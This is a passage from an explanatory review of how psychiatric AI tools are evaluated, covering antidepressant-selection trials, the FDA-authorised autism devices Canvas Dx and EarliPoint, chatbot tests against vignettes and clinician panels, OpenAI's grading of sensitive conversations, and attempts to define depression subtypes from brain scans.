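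The model sent patients with poor prospects to more intensive therapy, and the researchers had expected the gain to come from them, but the difference was significant only among the other patients. The model group also received more psychotherapy overall, 57% against 29%. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra therapy may explain the benefit, whether or not the model chose the right people for it. A third group given the same amount of psychotherapy without the model's advice would have settled this.

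A much smaller trial, AID-ME, tested software that estimated each patient's chance of remission on ten antidepressants or combinations. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* that 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) whose clinicians had the software reached remission, compared with none of the 19 whose clinicians had only questionnaire results and training in the guidelines. Funding ran out before the trial reached its planned enrollment.

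The researchers expected about 10% of the control group, or roughly two patients, to reach remission. If two had, the P value would have been about 0.19 instead of 0.01. The analysis also treated patients as independent, although the trial randomised clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. It is also unclear whether the predictions caused the difference between the groups. The software tracked symptoms and guided clinicians through treatment guidelines at every visit, whereas clinicians opened the predictions at 67% of first visits and hardly ever afterwards. The model also tended to rank the same drug, escitalopram, first. Many of the researchers worked for or owned shares in the company that made the software.

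### Patients' preferences and the PETRUSHKA trial

The largest recent success used a different outcome, whether patients stopped taking the prescribed drug. PETRUSHKA, an online tool developed at Oxford, ranks antidepressants by combining predictions from a patient's clinical and personal details with the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. In a randomised trial of 540 adults with major depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK, 17% of patients in the tool group had stopped their drug after eight weeks, compared with 27% in usual care.

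The University of Oxford (2026) called the antidepressant tool the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to prove effective, although Delgadillo and colleagues had reported a benefit from another in 2021. It is less certain that the tool improves symptoms than that it helps patients stay on the drug. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no difference in symptoms at eight weeks. At 24 weeks the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 in the tool group and 9.2 in usual care, but fewer than half of the patients in each group were included in that comparison. Patients and their doctors knew which group the patients were in. Assessors who did not know found no significant difference in symptoms at either time, according to Psychiatric News.

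Staying on a drug is easier to verify than feeling better, but it does not show that the drug helped, since a patient may tolerate a drug that does nothing. The question about side effects may also explain the result more than the predictions do. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist who wrote the accompanying editorial, saw the result as support for choosing drugs according to patients' preferences, after biomarker research had failed to find reproducible predictors of response to particular drugs.

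Simon and the trial's researchers also think the tool helps psychiatrists less than it helps general practitioners, because psychiatrists know the newer drugs better. The trial provides little evidence on this, because 460 of the 493 patients in the main analysis received treatment in primary care, which apparently leaves only 33 treated by psychiatrists.

### Why a trial does not need an agreed diagnosis

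A trial comparing a model's drug choices with doctors' could show a benefit even if "depression" were several illnesses and the researchers did not know it. Suppose 400 patients share the diagnosis, but half have illness A, which only drug 1 relieves, and half have illness B, which only drug 2 relieves. Doctors who cannot tell the illnesses apart choose the right drug half the time, so 50% of their patients recover. A model's choices, based on some clue in the patients' data, are right for 70%. If the researchers randomise 200 patients to each approach, each group will have about 100 people with each illness, and the recovery rates will be about 50% and 70%.

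Delgadillo's trial comes close to this situation. It included people with depression, anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive–compulsive disorder, and it used no formal diagnostic interviews. The trial still needs an enrolment rule so that clinicians know which patients the result applies to, but the rule could be "people who seek help from this service" or, in other trials, a biological marker.

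The outcome measure matters more. If the scale misclassified a random 20% of patients in both groups, the measured recovery rates in the example would be 50% and 62% instead of 50% and 70%. The benefit would look smaller than it is, but random errors would not create a benefit where none existed. Errors that favour one group can create a false benefit. Patients who know that a computer helped choose their drug may report feeling better for that reason, which may be why patients and blinded assessors gave different answers in PETRUSHKA.

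More models are now candidates for such trials. *PERMEPSY* describes a planned trial of 255 people with psychosis in five countries, comparing standard training in thinking skills with a version that a model adapts to each person. In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a tool for patients who have not responded to an antidepressant after four weeks. Using data on 1,307 American veterans, it separates a group with a 40% chance of responding by week 12 from one with an 11% chance, and it identifies 77% of these patients as candidates for a change of treatment. But a patient with an 11% chance on the current drug may have no better chance on the next one. To find out, researchers would have to randomise such patients to switch drugs or stay on the current one.

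## Autism devices: what a regulator accepts as the correct answer

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device for autism must show a regulator that the device is accurate. No laboratory test can settle an autism diagnosis, so the regulator has to accept something else as the correct answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the judgement of expert clinicians when it authorised Canvas Dx, which analyses questionnaires and home videos, in 2021, and EarliPoint, which tracks where a child looks, in 2022.

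In a final order, the FDA (2022) placed devices that help diagnose autism in class II, the middle tier of medical devices. Manufacturers must measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against "a reference method of diagnosis". The FDA did not specify the method, how many experts it must involve or how closely they must agree. It requires a label stating that the device is not for stand-alone diagnosis. Manufacturers of later products can take a shorter route to market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, as EarliPoint's manufacturer did using Canvas Dx as the comparison.

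### Canvas Dx: up to three specialists per child

A parent answers 18 or 21 questions on a phone, depending on the child's age, and uploads two short videos, which trained analysts score. A doctor answers another 13 or 15 questions. The software combines the answers into a number between 1 and 6. A number above the upper cut-off means "positive for autism", one below the lower cut-off means "negative", and one in between gives no result, which the company, Cognoa, now calls "indeterminate".

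The main trial, reported in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022), enrolled 711 children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or doctor suspected a developmental delay. Of these, 425 completed both the device's assessment and the specialists'. The pandemic closed 9 of the 14 sites and caused many of the losses.

A specialist examined each child and made a diagnosis using the DSM-5 criteria. A second specialist then read the medical history, watched a video of the examination and made a separate diagnosis. The first specialist was told not to reveal any conclusion on camera. If the two disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided. None of them knew the device's result.

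The first two specialists agreed on 79% of the children. If each diagnosed autism in about 29% of children, as the final panel did, they would have agreed on 59% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. That is lower than the 0.69 for autism in the DSM-5 field trials, perhaps partly because most of the children without autism had another developmental condition, such as a language disorder, and the second specialist saw only a recording. In about 12% of cases, the panel overruled the specialist who had met the child, although that specialist had felt at least somewhat certain 95% of the time.

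These are the results from the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*:

| Device result | Panel: autism | Panel: no autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

### Reading accuracy when most children get no result

Canvas Dx gave no result for 290 of the 425 children, or 68%. Its published accuracy figures cover only the other 135, with a sensitivity of 98% (63 of 64) and a specificity of 79% (56 of 71). The panel agreed with 81% of the device's positive results and 98% of its negative results.

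A parent could easily misread the sensitivity of 98%, which leaves out children who got no answer. Of the 122 children with autism, the device identified 63, missed one and gave no answer for 58, so an autistic child in this trial had about an even chance of getting a positive result.

Megerian and colleagues also write that sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5% if Canvas Dx could not abstain. Those figures are too low because they count every missing result as a mistake. A device forced to answer would get some of those children right. Tossing a coin for all 290 children without a result would give a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%. EarliTec, which makes EarliPoint, nevertheless used both low figures in its FDA submission, available on Innolitics, to show that its device was more accurate than Canvas Dx.

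The predictive values depend on who is tested, as Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) point out about diagnostic AI in general in *TRIAGE*. Almost half of the children who got a result from Canvas Dx had autism. If only 10% had autism, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a positive result would be right about 34% of the time instead of 81%.

Cognoa also chose how often the device would give no result. It agreed with the FDA on minimum predictive values of 65% for positive results and 85% for negative results, then set the cut-offs to stay above them. Moving the cut-offs further apart generally makes the results more accurate but leaves more children without one. Accuracy figures for such a device are therefore of little use without the share of children who got no result.

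The share of abstentions has been lower in later studies. It was 47.5% among 80 children in Missouri (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*) and 21% among 28 children at a Washington hospital (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*). Autism was much more common in these groups, at 60% and 68%, and Megerian and colleagues had expected fewer abstentions in such groups.

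In April 2025 the FDA (2025) approved a plan that lets Cognoa change the device's cut-offs, retrain its model and add questions without a new application, provided it follows agreed testing procedures. Cognoa ran no new clinical trial for that submission, and the accuracy figures in it come from the device's original version.

Cognoa now grades indeterminate results as low, moderate or high. In the company's development data, autism was present in 5% of children graded low, 25% of those graded moderate and 35% of those graded high, so even most children with a "high" indeterminate result did not have autism.

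### EarliPoint: accuracy and the expert's certainty

EarliPoint shows a toddler videos of social scenes and records where the child is looking 120 times a second. Software turns the gaze pattern into a diagnosis and three severity scores. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports two earlier studies with 1,089 children in total. Sensitivity was about 81% in both, and specificity was 90% in the first and 82% in the second.

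The main trial, published as *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), had usable data from 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six American sites. Expert clinicians diagnosed each child without knowing the device's result and rated their own certainty. EarliTec counted a diagnosis as certain if the rating was above 80%.

| Expert's diagnosis | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity | Device matched expert |
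|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% | 76% |
| Certain | 335 | 78.0% | 85.4% | 82% |
| Uncertain | 140 | 56.3% | 68.1% | 62% |

EarliTec wrote in its submission that the results were best, as expected, when the "ground truth" was more certain. This difference in results has two possible explanations, and the trial data are not enough to distinguish between them.

The first is that the experts were wrong more often when they were unsure. Suppose the device was really right about 82% of children in both groups, and all the certain diagnoses were correct. Random errors in 31% of the uncertain diagnoses would then lower its measured accuracy to 62%:

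0.82 × (1 − 2 × 0.31) + 0.31 = 0.62

An error rate of 31% is plausible for diagnoses that experts themselves rated as 80% certain or less. The second explanation is that every diagnosis was correct, but the children with uncertain diagnoses had milder or more mixed signs, which also made them harder for the device to classify. Researchers would have to reassess the 140 children a few years later to find out which explanation is right. The higher figure also isn't the device's true accuracy, since an expert can be certain and wrong.

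### Which children count in the 2026 figures

In March 2026 the FDA cleared EarliPoint for children up to 95 months old, using data from a second trial with older children. The new version adds a third result, "borderline", for scores just above the cut-off for autism. The manufacturer's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, gives a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% across both trials.

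Those percentages cover 676 of 1,064 children. EarliTec left out 252 children because the expert was uncertain of the diagnosis and another 136 because the device's result was borderline. When it counted the borderline children as negative but still left out those with uncertain diagnoses, sensitivity was 69.0% and specificity 84.9%.

Omitting borderline results is reasonable if the manufacturer also reports how common they are, because a clinician who sees "borderline" knows to look further. Omitting uncertain diagnoses is harder to defend because it removes hard cases from the test, as Shao and colleagues did when they excluded ambiguous tweets.

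The borderline category can also raise the device's reported sensitivity without finding more autistic children. In the group aged 16 to 30 months, the device identified the same 117 autistic children with or without the new category. Sensitivity rose from 78.0% to 84.8% because 12 autistic children previously classified as negative became borderline and were excluded from the calculation.

Reporting guidelines make choices like these easier to see. Under STARD, a checklist for diagnostic test studies that the earlier EarliPoint studies followed, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They should also state how they handled indeterminate results and whether the people applying the standard knew the new test's result. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to tests that use AI. As with the LEADING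 guideline, a study can follow STARD or STARD-AI and still have a weak reference standard.

### The case for copying scarce specialists

A device could be valuable even if specialists' diagnoses are not always correct. In the United States, families may wait as long as 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis, according to Megerian and colleagues. The diagnosis gives a child access to therapy that probably works better when it starts early. If a device gives the specialist's answer a year sooner, the child can start therapy a year earlier. If that answer is wrong, getting it sooner does more harm than waiting only if the treatment is harmful or delays the right one.

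The FDA used a similar argument when it weighed the risks of Canvas Dx. All the children in the trial already had suspected delays, and the agency reasoned that those wrongly treated for autism might still benefit from the therapy. All 15 children with false positive results had another developmental or behavioural condition.

The trial gives some evidence that the device can stand in for a specialist. Canvas Dx gave a result for 135 of the 425 children and matched the panel for 119 of them, or 88%. The specialist who examined the child also matched the panel about 88% of the time, but gave an answer for all 425 children. The specialist also had a vote on the panel, which raises the agreement between them.

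The evidence that the device shortens the wait for a diagnosis is weaker. The FDA compared the average age of diagnosis in the United States, 4.3 years, with 2.8 years in the trial. But the trial admitted only children under six, and the children its specialists diagnosed with autism were 2.96 years old on average. Most of the difference therefore comes from which children entered the trial.

In the Missouri study, children got a diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolment, while nearby specialist centres had typical waits of 180 to 264 days. However, the seven primary care doctors in the study had already trained to diagnose autism, so their training may explain much of the difference. Only three of the seven agreed that the device saved them time overall.

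Sohl and colleagues also report that Canvas Dx agreed with the doctors on all 42 children who got a result. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the doctors saw the result before they made their diagnosis and had answered one of the device's three questionnaires. The device ruled out autism in only 2 of the 32 children whom the doctors judged not to have it. The other 30 got no result, so the doctors had to rely on their own assessment.

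EarliPoint's first clearance also fitted the argument poorly because it allowed use only in specialised developmental disabilities centres, where families were already waiting for an appointment. The current clearance covers any qualified clinician, so the device can be used outside those centres.

### Whether the errors fall where specialists disagree

The argument for copying specialists is strongest if a device makes mistakes mainly on children about whom specialists disagree, because a different specialist might have given the family the same answer as the device. If the device errs on children whom any specialist would diagnose correctly, it introduces new mistakes.

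EarliPoint made errors more often in difficult cases, but more than half of its errors involved children whose expert was confident. Its result differed from the expert's diagnosis for 113 children. Of these, 53 were among the 140 whose diagnosis was uncertain, an error rate of 38%, against 18% for the rest. The other 60 were children whose expert was confident. The certainty ratings also measure only the expert's own doubt, and an expert may be sure of a diagnosis that a colleague would reject.

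Canvas Dx offers a more direct test because at least two specialists assessed every child in its trial. For five of the device's 15 false positives, one specialist had diagnosed autism. For the other ten, both specialists had ruled it out. Specialists disagreed about 21% of all the children in the trial, so about three disagreements among 15 children would be expected by chance, and five is not clearly more.

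Canvas Dx's indeterminate results do not closely match specialists' uncertainty either. Specialists were completely certain of the diagnosis for 71% of autistic children with a positive result and 64% of those with no result, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also completely certain about 95% of the 40 children with no developmental condition, but the device gave no result for 26 of the 40. An indeterminate result often means that the software lacked enough information, and a specialist may still find the child easy to diagnose.

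Some apparent errors may also be the specialists' mistakes. Girls made up 36% of the children in the Canvas Dx trial but 8 of the 15 false positives. This could be chance, or the device may be worse at recognising girls without autism. But Megerian and colleagues note that clinicians diagnose autism less often in girls and that even experienced specialists find girls harder to assess. If the panel missed autism in some of those eight girls, the trial counted correct results as errors. Megerian and colleagues planned a further study to compare the device's results with diagnoses over time, including in children who met the criteria for autism only later.

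## Chatbots: written cases and clinician panels as the reference

Specialists examined every child in the Canvas Dx and EarliPoint trials. Researchers who test how a chatbot handles mental illness often have no patient to examine, so they need another source of correct answers. Some use written cases with a predetermined diagnosis. Others ask a panel of clinicians to judge the chatbot's replies.

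### Cases written to fit a diagnosis

The writer of a case vignette picks a diagnosis and then describes a patient who meets the criteria for it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the description and names a disorder. It scores a point if its answer matches the writer's diagnosis.

Written cases make testing cheap and easy to repeat, and they let researchers change one detail and keep the rest the same. Morgado describes a study that varied the patient's race in psychiatric vignettes given to four models. The models recommended worse treatment when the text indicated that the patient was African American, although their diagnoses changed little. That finding holds even if the vignette writer's diagnosis is debatable, because two otherwise identical patients should get the same treatment.

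Whoever writes a vignette has already done the hardest part of the clinician's work, which is finding the relevant facts and deciding which accounts to trust. Suppose a case describes a woman who has had low mood, poor sleep and no appetite for a month, and who two years ago slept three hours a night for ten days and spent her savings. The earlier episode strongly suggests bipolar disorder. In a clinic she might complain only of tiredness, and the episode would come up only if the doctor asked about it. She might remember those ten days as the best of her life while her husband remembers a disaster, and the doctor would have to decide whose account to rely on. If the low mood had come first, a careful doctor would have diagnosed depression, and the diagnosis could have been corrected only after the ten-day episode.

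### Models against clinicians

Some studies use patients' own words instead. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared language models with mental health professionals at diagnosing personality disorders from verbatim transcripts of interviews in which patients told their life stories. The transcripts were often more than 30 pages long. It reports that the models scored higher than the professionals but were also prone to bias and overconfidence.

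The professionals agreed poorly with one another, which makes it hard to say what the models were better at. The researchers suggest that the text-only format held the professionals back, since they normally see and hear the patient. The study also covered only a few patients, because reading text from more of them would have exhausted the professionals.

Results are weaker when models screen for several disorders. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), accuracy on patients' narratives ranged from 49% to 86%, depending on the model and the task. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, was only 0.16 to 0.38. Like kappa, it can be low despite high accuracy when a disorder is uncommon.

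The models in that study leaned towards a diagnosis when a narrative mentioned impaired functioning, and away from one when it mentioned protective circumstances, such as a supportive family. The first tendency matches the DSM, which requires distress or impairment. The second can lead a model to discount real symptoms, since a patient with a supportive family can still be severely depressed.

### Putting the questions back

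In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a model on interviewing patients, which a written vignette leaves out. They trained the model by having it interview simulated patients, then tested it in text chats with 32 psychiatrists who played patients. The psychiatrists revealed important facts, such as a failed treatment or a hidden risk, only if the model built rapport and asked the right questions. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview.

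The panel rated the list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of the trained model's interviews, compared with 33% for the same model before this training. Much of the gain probably came from asking more questions, because the trained model typically took 60 turns and the untrained one 8. The trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 47% of interviews. In a separate set of simulated interviews, it left out at least one critical question 61% of the time. No psychiatrist conducted the interviews for comparison, so we cannot tell from this study whether the model is better or worse than a clinician.

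Psychiatrists who checked the 127 scenarios for the simulated interviews agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.93 on AC1, a statistic similar to kappa that tends to be higher when most answers are the same. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed far less on major depression. Agreeing on the scenarios was much easier because whoever wrote each one had already decided what was wrong with the patient.

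Conversation also brings problems that a single written case cannot reveal. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), which found that models' detection of suicidal thoughts worsened relative to clinicians' over the course of a conversation. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and had a scripted user keep asking for an explanation. The models became more certain over the four turns, although they had learned nothing new about the event. This is a fault whichever explanation is true, so the study did not need a correct answer to detect it.

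### Microsoft's cases had an answer from outside the interview

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

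These are written cases too, but a real patient lies behind each one. The journal publishes the hospital's record together with the final diagnosis, which often rests on a biopsy, a culture or some other test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, describe how they turned the records into a test:

1. The physician or AI system gets a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests.
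2. A language model with access to the full record reveals only what the physician or system asks for. If the hospital never ran a test, this model invents a plausible result that fits the case.
3. Another language model compares the proposed diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5, meaning that treatment would stay largely the same, counts as correct.

Physicians checked 112 of the final verdicts. Their agreement with the grading model (kappa) was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians' diagnoses. In four of the five disagreements, the reviewing physicians thought the grading model was too strict.

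When MAI-DxO and a physician disagreed, the published diagnosis provided an answer that didn't depend on either opinion. Microsoft can therefore fairly say that its system beat the physicians on these cases, although the journal's cases had all eventually been solved and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The same method would be less informative in psychiatry, because a model playing the patient would base every answer on a case whose author had a diagnosis in mind, and there would be no test result to contradict that diagnosis.

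Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Physicians' judgement will then be the reference in general medicine too, at least until test results come back.

### How OpenAI defined a good response

Written cases suit questions with one correct answer. A chatbot company also has to decide how its product should reply to a user who says aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and OpenAI consulted clinicians about such replies.

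OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covers three categories: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each, OpenAI wrote a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, explaining how to recognise such conversations and what good and bad responses look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and measure its performance.

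More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal responses, and others rated responses from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether the model's response was desirable for 71% to 77% of responses. OpenAI gives no figure for how often clinicians agree that a user shows signs of psychosis. The percentages also include agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians approved of half the responses, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%.

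Agreement was worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses on eight factors using the same calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters score the same response alike and near 0 when they don't, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect the clearest rules. The researchers attribute this to different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive a model should be. Each psychiatrist had a coherent philosophy, so a majority vote would decide which philosophy the model learns rather than cancel out random mistakes.

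### Compliance above the experts' own agreement

OpenAI also used automated graders to score the models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each category. The results are high, and they improved faster than the clinicians' ratings did:

| Category | Fall in undesirable responses, by clinicians' ratings (new GPT-5 against GPT-4o) | Compliance by automated grading (previous GPT-5, then new) | Fall in failures that this implies |
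|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50%, then 97% | 94% |

A model can comply with a guide 92% of the time even though experts agree on at most 77% of responses, because compliance is graded against that one guide, while clinicians can judge by different standards. If the guide requires the model to mention a crisis line whenever a user talks of wanting to die, a response that does so complies, even if half of all psychiatrists would rather have asked first what happened that day.

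The 92% figure therefore doesn't mean that a clinician would approve of 92% of the responses. When two clinicians disagree about a response, one of them has rejected it. With 77% agreement, they disagree about 23% of responses, so on average each rejected at least 11.5%. That minimum applies to the mix of old and new models that the clinicians rated, and the new model alone may have done better.

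When the clinicians' verdicts are the reference, panel agreement limits how often even a perfect grader can be expected to match a clinician. If the clinicians' mistakes were independent, 74% agreement would imply that each was right about 85% of the time, so a perfect grader would match any one of them on about 85% of responses. A grader that matched one clinician 95% of the time would have learned that clinician's preferences. OpenAI does not report how often its automated graders matched the clinicians, and an automated rater's cut-off can be far from a human's, as Lin found with the 880 ways of rating the same interviews.

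OpenAI trained the model on the same guides that it used for scoring, so the model should do better against those guides than against clinicians with their own views. This could explain the gap between the graders and the clinicians, but there are also innocent explanations. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated comparison was with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the conversations may have differed.

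### Counting rare states among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The London newspaper City AM, in *ChatGPT*, converted the first figure to roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

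Such estimates depend heavily on small error rates. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 80% of them, or 560. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, that adds about 100 people, and the estimate is 0.066%, close to the true rate of 0.07%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, that adds about 1,000 people. The estimate is then 0.156%, more than double the true rate, and only 36% of the flagged users show real signs. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would report a prevalence of 0.07% even if nobody was ill.

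OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It explains that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and warns that its estimates may change materially. Clinicians could correct for the false alarms by reviewing a sample of flagged conversations, but the missed cases are harder to find. In the example, 140 people with real signs are among some 998,000 unflagged users, so a clinician would have to review about 7,000 of those users, on average, to find one.

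Even a perfect detector of signs of psychosis in text would not reliably count the people who have it. A novelist may use ChatGPT to write a delusional character's lines, and a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him may only ever ask it for recipes. A diagnostic interview could settle both cases. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is not a DSM diagnosis, so there is no established interview for it, and OpenAI's guide serves as both the definition and the test.

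### Checking the labels against what happened to users

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further changes intended to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over a long conversation or across several. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, called safety summaries, that ChatGPT can consult later. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

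OpenAI ran these tests on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The people who designed the conversations decided in advance that the user was in danger, just as a vignette writer decides that the patient has bipolar disorder.

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares its labels with what later happened to the users. Researchers could do so by inviting consenting users to a structured interview within days of a conversation. Most of the invitations would have to go to flagged users, because 10,000 interviews with randomly chosen users would find only about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania if the 0.07% estimate is right.

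Following users for longer could show whether the flagged ones were more likely to enter hospital or attempt suicide. But ChatGPT directs users flagged as at risk to crisis lines and professional care. If that help works, a correctly flagged user may never have a crisis, and the researchers would count the flag as a false alarm. The VA has the same problem with REACH VET, which is meant to prevent the deaths its model predicts.

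## Looking for a biological reference: depression subtypes and Alzheimer's disease

Interviews, questionnaires and expert panels can all be wrong about the same patient, because they all depend on what the patient reports and how the patient behaves. A measurement of the illness itself would give researchers a separate check. Psychiatrists have looked for one in depression by grouping patients according to their brain scans. The best-known attempt produced four subtypes, but another team that repeated the method found no good evidence of them in its own patients. Neurologists have found such a measurement for Alzheimer's disease, but they now disagree about who has the disease.

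### Four subtypes of depression

Depression may be several illnesses, so Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for groups among the patients before training a model to recognise them. They started with 220 people who were currently depressed and had not improved on at least two antidepressants, and worked in four steps:

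1. They scanned each patient at rest and measured functional connectivity between every pair of 258 brain regions. This gave 33,154 connections per person.
2. They kept fewer than 200 connections, choosing those that correlated best with the patients' scores on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale.
3. They used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that match each other as closely as possible. It produced two pairs of sums. One involved loss of pleasure and slowed movement, the other anxiety and insomnia.
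4. They gave each patient two scores, one for each weighted sum of connections, and used a clustering program to put patients with similar scores together. They settled on four groups.

The groups differed in their average symptoms, and 90% of the 50 patients who had a second scan a few weeks later fell into the same group. The most striking result came from 124 patients who received five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates part of the brain through the scalp with magnetic pulses.

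| Subtype | Patients treated | Patients who improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
| 2 | 16 | 4 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 41 | 25 (61.0%) |
| 4 | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |

"Improved" here means a fall of more than 25% in the Hamilton scale score, half the reduction antidepressant trials usually require. All 124 patients received the real treatment, so some may have improved for reasons other than the treatment.

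Conor Liston, the senior researcher, compared ordinary diagnosis to election polling, where the answer depends on how you ask the question. "Brain scans are objective," he said, according to Tumolo. Even if the scans are objective, the researchers chose which connections to use by how well they matched Hamilton scores, so clinicians' ratings helped shape the subtypes.

### Repeating the method on other patients

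Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They kept 150 of 37,675 connections and ran the canonical correlation analysis. The two correlations between brain connections and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Without further analysis, they would have reported a successful replication.

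Instead they shuffled the symptom scores, so that each patient's scan was paired with someone else's symptoms and any match was due to chance. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of connections. They did this 1,999 times, and about 64% of the shuffles gave a first correlation at least as high as the one in the real data.

The conventional significance test, which Drysdale and colleagues had relied on, had given a P value below 0.0001 for the same data. That test does not account for the researchers having already picked the 150 most promising connections out of nearly 38,000. Both studies also had too few patients, about 1.3 for each variable, while textbooks recommend 10 to 42 for this kind of analysis. With so many weights to adjust, the procedure can find a near-perfect match in almost any data.

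Dinga and colleagues then chose the connections and weights using nine-tenths of the patients and applied them to the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The average correlations in the held-out patients were 0.07 and −0.07, effectively zero. Leaving out a single patient changed the weights dramatically, which also changed where the other patients fell relative to the groups.

The evidence for distinct groups was also weak. On the index used to choose the number of groups, four had scored best in the original study, but three scored best in the Dutch data. To test whether those three groups were meaningful, the researchers generated artificial patient data from a single continuous, bell-shaped distribution with no groups and clustered it in the same way. On that index, 45% of the artificial data sets scored at least as well as the real one.

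This is strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence against the subtypes. A quarter of the Dutch patients had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30% were not depressed on the day of the scan, whereas all of Drysdale's patients were in a depressive episode that had resisted treatment. The Dutch patients also rated their own symptoms. Real subtypes of severe depression could have gone undetected in this group.

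Dinga and colleagues also credit the original study with one result they could not explain away. Drysdale's team had assigned 92 further patients to the four groups by their scans alone, and those patients' symptoms resembled those of the original groups. This should not happen unless brain connections and symptoms are really linked, but it does not show that the link divides patients into four distinct groups.

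### Why clustering always returns groups

The clustering program starts with each patient in a separate group. It repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The researcher then chooses how many groups to keep. Choosing four gives four groups, whether or not there are gaps in the data between them.

Suppose a team sorts 1,000 adults into four groups by height. If it repeats the sorting a month later, nearly everyone will fall into the same group, and a team in another city will get much the same groups. The groups will also differ in weight and shoe size, and perhaps in the dose of a medicine that suits them. But they aren't four distinct kinds of people, because height varies continuously.

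The usual evidence for subtypes is that the groups are stable, replicate and differ in other ways. This can show that the underlying measurement is real and useful without showing that the groups are real. To test for the groups, researchers have to compare their data with a continuous distribution that has no separate groups, as Dinga and colleagues did.

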